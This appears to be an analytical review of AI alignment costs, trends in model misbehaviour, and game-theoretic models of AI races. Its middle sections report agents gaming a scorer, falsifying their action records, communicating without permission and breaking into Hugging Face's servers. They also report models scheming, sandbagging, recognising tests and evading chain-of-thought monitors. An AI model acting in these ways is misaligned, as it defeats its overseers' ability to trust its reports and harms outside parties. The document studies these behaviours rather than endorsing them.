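On these figures, training a model to refuse most harmful requests lowers its performance by a point or two and causes some annoying refusals. Effects this small are a good reason to expect companies to use such methods voluntarily. But they are weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that care adds at least 50% or two years to development, because his claim is about how long it takes to trust a far more capable system. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* treats competitiveness, verification and scaling as separate parts of a safety goal. Keeping the performance loss small helps with competitiveness, but someone still has to check that the model is aligned, and have reason to believe that the same methods will work on its successors.

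Most of the experiments measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks. A model that behaves well only when it thinks people are watching could pass all of these tests. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples could produce effective refusals, and they suspect that safety training mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. If they are right, refusals take little training because the model was already close to making them. It may be much further from behaving reliably when nobody is checking.

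Today's methods may also stop working once people can't judge a model's answers. Leike expects developers to need AI systems to help them judge, and in 2022 the tools for doing this well were still in development. The fall from nine months to three came from repeating a familiar process, so it doesn't show how long a new one would take to develop. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they weren't facing problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but they defend working on current models because it quickly shows which methods succeed.

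Optimists can point to how quickly the methods have improved. In March 2025, Huang and colleagues' harshest safety training lowered a reasoning model's performance by 31 points. Twenty months later, Sun and colleagues reported a loss of less than one point, though on a smaller model and different tests. This is encouraging for problems that researchers can measure, because they could see the lost points after every experiment and try something else. If a model were hiding a bad motive, they might have no score to improve. Young makes a related point about the mathematical theory, which takes the direction of safety as given. A developer could choose the wrong direction and move a model a long way in it with almost no loss in performance.

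A better test of Yudkowsky's claim would measure how long it takes to establish trust in a model. One team could secretly train flaws into several models, such as a tendency to sabotage a certain kind of research, and leave other models alone. A second team would try to work out which models had flaws and what the flaws were. The result would be the time the second team needed to find 90% of the flaws with few false alarms. Researchers could repeat the test with each new generation of models, keeping the second team the same size.

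Suppose the search takes two weeks for the first generation and 50% longer for each generation than for the one before. If a new generation appears every four months, the search will take more than four months by the seventh. An alignment-first company would then fall further behind with every model, even if alignment didn't make its models perform any worse. If the search stayed at two weeks, or if AI tools shortened it, a modest lead would be enough to cover the delay.

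The same experiment could test whether a training method that worked on one generation of models also works on the next. Researchers would apply the method unchanged to the newer model, on problems where they knew the right answers but the people judging the model did not. If the method failed, they would record how long it took to find one that worked. This would measure part of the extra time directly, which benchmark scores can't do. The result would be only a lower limit, because flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find than flaws that develop by themselves, and a more capable model might recognise the test.

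## Whether models become better aligned as they become more capable

If every generation of models were better aligned than the last, a company could advance capabilities as fast as it liked and still end up with an aligned system. People who expect alignment by default therefore predict that more capable models will misbehave less often, even when nobody is likely to notice.

Pessimists also expect misconduct to become less frequent, at least for a while, because training discourages the misconduct developers can see. They disagree with optimists about how models behave when they have no reason to think anyone is checking, and about how much damage the remaining failures will do.

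The total harm from misaligned behaviour is roughly

*H* = *N* × *f* × *d*

where *N* is the number of tasks people give a model, *f* is the share on which it misbehaves, and *d* is the average damage when it does. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but people give it twice as many tasks, and each failure does three times the damage because the model has access to more computers. Total harm then triples, although the new model looks better aligned on most tests. Nearly all published figures are estimates of *f*.

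### Fewer failures per task

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, a long document about how they tested it. In late 2025, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour. In a later card, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures. It took fewer risky actions on its own initiative, made things up less often and flattered users less. It still did less well than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. The more capable models were therefore also better behaved, as optimists would expect.

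The trend has exceptions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as violations as it took them. They were therefore not the kind of mistake that comes from ignorance, which greater capability should fix.

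OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a clearer improvement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the initial training text to how the company graded the model's work. Alignment work and capability increased together, so the comparison can't show that capability alone would have produced the improvement. The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, behaved badly enough in internal tests that OpenAI shelved it.

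*Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. About 25 of the 44 incidents of misalignment it analysed involved deception, and in five of them the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely. METR blames this misconduct on training that rewards results instead of honest effort.

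These figures cover a single period, so they don't show a trend. But they suggest how misconduct could become more common even while models improve on every kind of task. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of short tasks and 16% of long ones, and long tasks make up a tenth of its work, so it cheats on 2.5% of its tasks overall. Its successor cheats half as often on both kinds, but because it is more capable, people give it long tasks half the time. The successor cheats on 4.25% of its tasks.

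### Training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which reports an experiment in training models not to scheme. Scheming means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Goals are hard to observe, so the researchers counted covert actions instead. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Secretly breaking a rule would count, as would doing badly on a test on purpose. The researchers found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

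*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how versions of o3 and o4-mini were trained to read a general policy against scheming and reason about it before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. The paper reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests across more than 180 simulated situations that differed greatly from the training tasks.

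The improvement carried over to situations that the training had not covered, but the training was aimed specifically at scheming. Before it, o3 acted covertly in 13% of the tests even though it was one of the most capable models of its time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that developers can reduce misconduct than that misconduct disappears on its own as models become more capable.

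Its main weakness is that the models often recognised the tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers showed that believing they were being tested caused models to scheme less. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Robert Wiblin that time is running out to study scheming while models are capable enough to do it but can't yet hide it completely.

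### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method, but ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible because the specified flaw does not let anyone reach the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

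According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible exercise left a request for help on 8 July where other agents could read it. This became a message board that about 1,200 agents used to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened.

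The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so hundreds of them cooperated on ways to trick the scorer or tamper with it. Some learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of this. On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They broke into its servers and obtained some private data before the company locked them out on 13 July.

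METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and that this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Some agents also wanted to help their peers, and a few gave up their own chance of passing so the group could learn from an experiment.

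They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got its flag, so they could have passed on the first day by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. METR found no agent that decided the attack was allowed, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because this would be manipulative. But more than 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

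OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four causes in the models' behaviour: agents cheated to earn rewards, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

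OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. This is strong evidence against the idea that further training quickly moves models towards the good behaviour they learned from human text. Training can make a model's behaviour better or worse, depending on which behaviour it rewards.

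Optimists can point out that the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no plan to take over anything larger. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and they wrote their plans down. OpenAI says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. It ran the exercises without the safeguards that protect its public products. In a later test, it found that models could be over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

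These are good reasons to think ordinary safeguards would have prevented this particular attack. But OpenAI knew what its monitors were supposed to find when it improved them, and METR's inquiry did not cover the safeguards. METR also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught any.

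OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, it accidentally gave some of them tasks that required files they couldn't reach, and one left a note asking others for a missing file. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, before the managers in charge understood how the agents were communicating. The agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

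OpenAI dealt with a symptom first, like the team in Soares's 2017 warning. It repaired the damaged service in a few days but had not yet changed what made the agents cheat. It later paused some training while it worked on that cause.

### Worse consequences per failure

OpenAI compares the agents' cheating to that of an old game-playing AI, which was supposed to finish a boat race but kept circling to collect the same targets for points. Both systems earned reward without doing what their developers wanted. The old system's cheating was harmless, but the agents in July could find unknown security flaws and work on them together for days. OpenAI says most cheating is still simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website, but that the methods have become more complex as models have become more capable.

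A better aligned model can be more dangerous than its predecessor. According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic described the model as its best aligned so far "by a significant margin", but also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk. It took misaligned actions less often than earlier models, but those actions could do more harm.

Each failure does more damage as models become more capable, which supports the pessimists, though total harm could still fall if failures became rare fast enough. Companies can also limit the damage by giving models less access. But if a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, failures would have to be extremely rare, and a company could not measure their rate by waiting for them to happen.

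### Tests that models recognise

Test results are reliable only if models behave the same way outside tests. Suppose a model recognises a share *p* of its tests, misbehaves at the rate *a* when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at the rate *u* when it doesn't. The rate that researchers measure is

*m* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*u*

If a model recognises 90% of its tests, and misbehaves in 0.1% of the tests it recognises and 4% of those it doesn't, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.49%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 99% of its tests, they will measure about 0.14%. Misbehaviour would seem to have fallen by more than two thirds, although the successor still misbehaves 4% of the time when it treats a situation as real.

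The ability to recognize a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, seems to be growing. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also found considerable awareness in Mythos 5, but the model did not always say that it was being tested. Counting only the times a model says so therefore underestimates how often it recognizes a test.

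Anthropic tried to measure how much test awareness affects Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misconduct. The result is fairly reassuring about that model, because its conduct should have become much worse if it had been behaving well only for the tests. But the method works only if researchers can find and suppress all the relevant activity. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that test awareness is not yet distorting the results much, but he expects later models to recognise tests better and mention it less.

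*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic still underestimates the problem. It adds that most of the AI judges came from the same model family as Opus 4.8. If they share its blind spots, their agreement is less convincing than agreement between independent judges. The critique claims only that Anthropic was more confident about some results than its methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

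### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers can also look for misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Garriga-Alonso's case for optimism depends partly on this, and so does OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught the July attack.

OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes two kinds of test that OpenAI ran. In one, OpenAI measured how much the model's reasoning revealed about any misconduct, without trying to change its behaviour. In the other, it gave the model a reason to evade the monitors.

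When told to evade detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also stresses that Astra did most of this only when instructed to, and that the model breaks safety and security rules less often than its predecessor.

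That defence is reasonable, but it relies on OpenAI's ability to detect broken rules. If the monitors that flagged misconduct in the 54,000 coding tasks relied partly on the chain of thought, Astra may have been flagged less partly because its reasoning revealed less. OpenAI could test this by having people review a sample of both models' actions without seeing the reasoning, and checking whether Astra still committed only half as much misconduct.

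Competition could make models' reasoning still harder to read. Astra uses a looped transformer, an architecture that passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking internally before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the example it set, because other companies might take the method further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on a common industry standard. Without one, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable might have to give up some efficiency, adding to the alignment tax.

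### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk rating has become less favourable as its uncertainty has grown. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic said it had rated Claude Fable 5's alignment risk as very low and found no new cause for concern in Opus 5. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic did consider the risk higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. On 1 September, three weeks before Opus 5.5 came out, Anthropic changed the rating to "low rather than very low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

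Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The change supports the pessimists only indirectly, because it weakens the evidence for steady improvement without showing that the new models have worse motives. It matters more for the choice between alignment-first and momentum-driven development. As good evidence becomes harder to obtain, a company that waits for it will have to wait longer, and a company that fixes problems as they appear may miss some of them.

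## What models of AI races say about safety and speed

How much care a company gives up to avoid losing a race depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Their models of AI races leave out most of what happens inside real companies, but they show when a developer would cut corners on safety despite knowing this could end in disaster.

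### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of

*c* − *s*

builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team.

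In this model, a team that is 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival in capability can take up to 0.3 more care without falling behind. If *μ* is small, the teams have similar abilities and any of them can win by dropping its precautions. If *μ* is large, ability usually decides the race and dropping precautions gains a team little.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what they call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

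Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things change:

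- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. A win is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *ε* × *se*/*μ*.
- If it wins, its AI is a little less likely to succeed. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

As long as the gain is larger than the cost, every team keeps cutting. They stop when the two are equal, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). No team can then do better by changing its choice alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is

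1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*.

When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, the chance that the winner's AI fails is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the chance is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Two teams with an enmity of 1 would both gain by agreeing on complete safety, because each would still win half the time and the winner's AI would always work. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust, all of which reduce either the number of rivals or their enmity.

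### When rivals know where they stand

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. They compared teams that know no one's capability, teams that know only their own (private information), and teams that know everyone's (public information).

With public information, the strongest team only has to worry about the second strongest. If its lead is *Δ* and the enmity between teams is *e*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level at least *Δ* lower, and winning with so little safety would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

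Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Enmity | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, teams with private or public information take more risk than teams with none. Which kind of information is more dangerous depends on the race. In the table, the two are equally dangerous for bitter rivals, and public information is safer for less hostile teams. But if *μ* rises to 3, two bitter rivals face a 15% chance of disaster with private information and 30% with public. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, so the danger is high only if every team is weak. If they know everyone's capability, the danger is high whenever the race is close.

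These results depend on the assumption that the slightest advantage wins the race. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, instead assume that an advantage only improves a team's odds. In their model, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut more corners. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. When a lead matters less, public information is often safer.

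One version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the risk depends on the losers' safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be weak teams that have skimped more on safety, and partly because each team is tempted to leave safety to the others. This version more closely resembles an industry where the second-place company also runs powerful systems.

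### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. Carlsmith thinks the race could be more like a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, and the hare if not.

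In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. Each believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds the system first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too, since coming first lowers the risk and gives it more say over the future. If it expects its rival to wait, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

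Carlsmith doesn't put a number on how much each country wants to win, but enmity can fill the gap. Let a future led by one's own country be worth 1, extinction 0, and a future led by the rival 1 − *e*. Suppose that waiting together leads to a future halfway between the two, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to come first. The value to either country is then:

| What happens | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
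|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| It rushes and the rival waits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| It waits and the rival rushes | 0.2 | 0 |

At an enmity of 0.5, the game is a stag hunt, because each country does best by doing what its rival does. Above about 0.89, including at an enmity of 1, rushing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. On Carlsmith's figures, it makes sense for a country to rush against a waiting rival only if it considers a rival-led future almost as bad as extinction.

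The result also depends on how much waiting reduces the risk of extinction. At an enmity of 0.5, either country would do better by rushing unless waiting together brings that risk below a third.

In a stag hunt, expectations can decide the outcome. This supports the warning from the consultant who criticised Plan A that talk of a race can help create one. Carlsmith adds that waiting could be the only sensible choice for both countries if a second reckless project adds more danger than its benefits justify. But he warns that real players may have false beliefs. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the other side does, and won't want an agreement to slow down.

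### Firms that can watch and respond

Companies see what their rivals release and can speed up or slow down in response. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each choose, at any moment, any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed).

A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs given that it has not yet happened. The hazard can grow as the leader gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

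Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at the rate *α* and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate *β*. If both firms advance together, their profits therefore grow at the rate *α* − *β*. Fudenberg and Koh compare these gains with the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up the danger of racing from the threshold onwards:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
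| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

Below the lower limit, two firms that trusted each other completely would still race, because the extra profits outweigh the danger to them. Above the upper limit, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt.

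In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that are level at the threshold would each earn about 16% more by pacing forever than by racing forever. But if one firm is slightly ahead and its rival races whatever happens, the leader loses about 1.5% by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing, so it would not slow down. It would slow down if the rival were going to pace later.

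Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less speed. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that want to pace also do better to start early. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leading firm prefers to keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

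When the hazard is below the lower limit, firms race forever, and even a small hazard makes disaster almost certain if it lasts long enough. Firms accept this because they care less about profits in the distant future. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

In the race described so far, each firm can see what the other has built. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so some of their progress is hidden from rivals. Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden for six months, and developing AI safely means moving at half of full speed. A firm that has agreed to the slower pace could secretly race for those six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When its rival finds out, it can start racing too, but that won't erase the lead.

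The longer a firm's progress stays hidden from its rivals, the more it gains by cheating. If the hazard is very high, pacing lasts however long rivals take to discover that progress, because cheating isn't worth the danger, while if the hazard is very low, pacing fails whatever the delay. In most of the range between these extremes, pacing lasts only if firms discover each other's progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, like those in Amodei's proposal, could shorten the delay. The evaluators would have to tell rival companies how far each one had got, as well as whether its systems seemed safe.

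### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race speeds up development. The model follows three companies through a "takeoff", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and sells the rest to customers.

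In one model of an AI race, a catastrophe at any one of three companies destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, which companies that finish earlier are more likely to win. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, the answer is just the monthly discount rate *r*, which is 0.25%. With *N* companies racing, it is

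*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *κ* is how strongly the prize rewards an early finish, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry is worth. The first part is 0.75%, three times the common rule's figure, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The prize contributes another 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. A racing company therefore turns down many months of delay that all three would accept together.

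| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule cuts research computing by a factor of more than 800, but it makes the takeoff less than four times as long. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a slow company has far more of it by the later stages. Research also has diminishing returns, since quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish by four months.

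One company acting alone reduces the risk much less than all three acting together. If it adopts the tiny research share set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about 27% of what would follow if all three companies adopted the rule. The rivals slow down partly because they have one fewer serious competitor. If the prize were smaller, one company's restraint could instead make its rivals speed up.

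Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would speed up the whole industry equally, so they would all choose the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

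### An agreement without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much by going faster, but the audits could lead companies to do more safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but the companies would respond to the greater safety by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same 25% safety share under a common rule, the probability would be about 4%.

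Gan's model shows what extra safety work would achieve under its assumptions. It contains no auditors, so it can't show whether audits would lead companies to do that work or whether auditors would notice a dangerous system.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, and treats them as illustrative judgements, not findings. Gan then assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that split. The model calculates the 69 months, but that figure depends on these assumptions and on how much a month of research improves safety. Gan sets that improvement using another AI Futures Project judgement, that requiring safety cases would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

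The calibration fails if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then leads racing companies to settle on a 50% research share. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a company that hurries is exposed to it for less time. With the original strength of contest and a 9-month takeoff, the companies put 95% of their computing power into research. The direction of the result therefore stays the same, but the companies no longer behave as Gan assumed.

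The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Discounting and the shared danger alone then push companies above a 50% research share, so the contest isn't needed to explain that share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%. Those are general forecasts, and the probability should be higher assuming a full-speed takeoff, but anyone who still puts it below about 12% can't use the figures in the table.

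The calibration works at a full-speed probability of 25%. Racing then leads to catastrophe 25% of the time, and the common rule does so about 4% of the time. The common rule still does much better, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment on whether people behave as the models assume. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other person.

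In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 instead of 1 when the rival played safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, with the 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

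Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, but the data supported neither. They expected people to play safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, and it didn't. They added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. They are inconsistent about the direction of this difference, reporting more unsafe play at the two higher risks in one caption but less in the regressions and discussion.

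The paper's title comes from unplanned analyses, in which people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version that excluded the opening move, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.9, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. In the statistical model registered in advance, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3, which could plausibly have been chance (*p* = 0.057).

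The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. After both players had played safe, each step a player was behind multiplied their odds of playing unsafe next by about 1.3. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's opening move. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another, but much less to the claim in the paper's title.

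A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the danger in the AI race models falls on everyone. Most players were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, playing for points over about ten rounds. Another experiment could easily test how they would behave if their recklessness could ruin both players.

Using language models as players would be cheaper, but when Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game for *Humans Are More Diverse*, some lost track of the score even though they could recite the rules. Rewording the game without changing its rules could also change how the models played.

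### Where the different conclusions come from

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency makes it safer. They differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns a rival is close only has more reason to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep an agreement by threatening to race if the other side breaks it, which works only if they can see a breach.

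The same difference explains why Gan expects voluntary pledges on speed to fail. In Gan's model, each company chooses a research share and keeps it, so none can punish a rival for breaking a pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic if companies can observe each other's progress within weeks, in which case a pledge might hold without a law. Gan's model is probably more realistic if companies learn of a rival's progress only when the rival releases a product.

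The speed of alignment research matters at least as much. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safety threshold rises steadily by itself, so anyone who waits long enough becomes safe. In Gan's model, if safety research yielded no knowledge, a month of delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. People who think alignment is very hard have the strongest reason to want a slowdown, but if safety advances slowly, a firm that keeps to the threshold must advance slowly too, so it has more to gain by racing.

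The mathematical models also assume that competitors agree about the danger. But one company may think the chance of catastrophe is 25% and another 1%. The second company would see little reason to wait, and could believe that the first was asking it to slow down for commercial reasons. If the companies shared better evidence about the risk, they might therefore behave differently even if their values and profits stayed the same.

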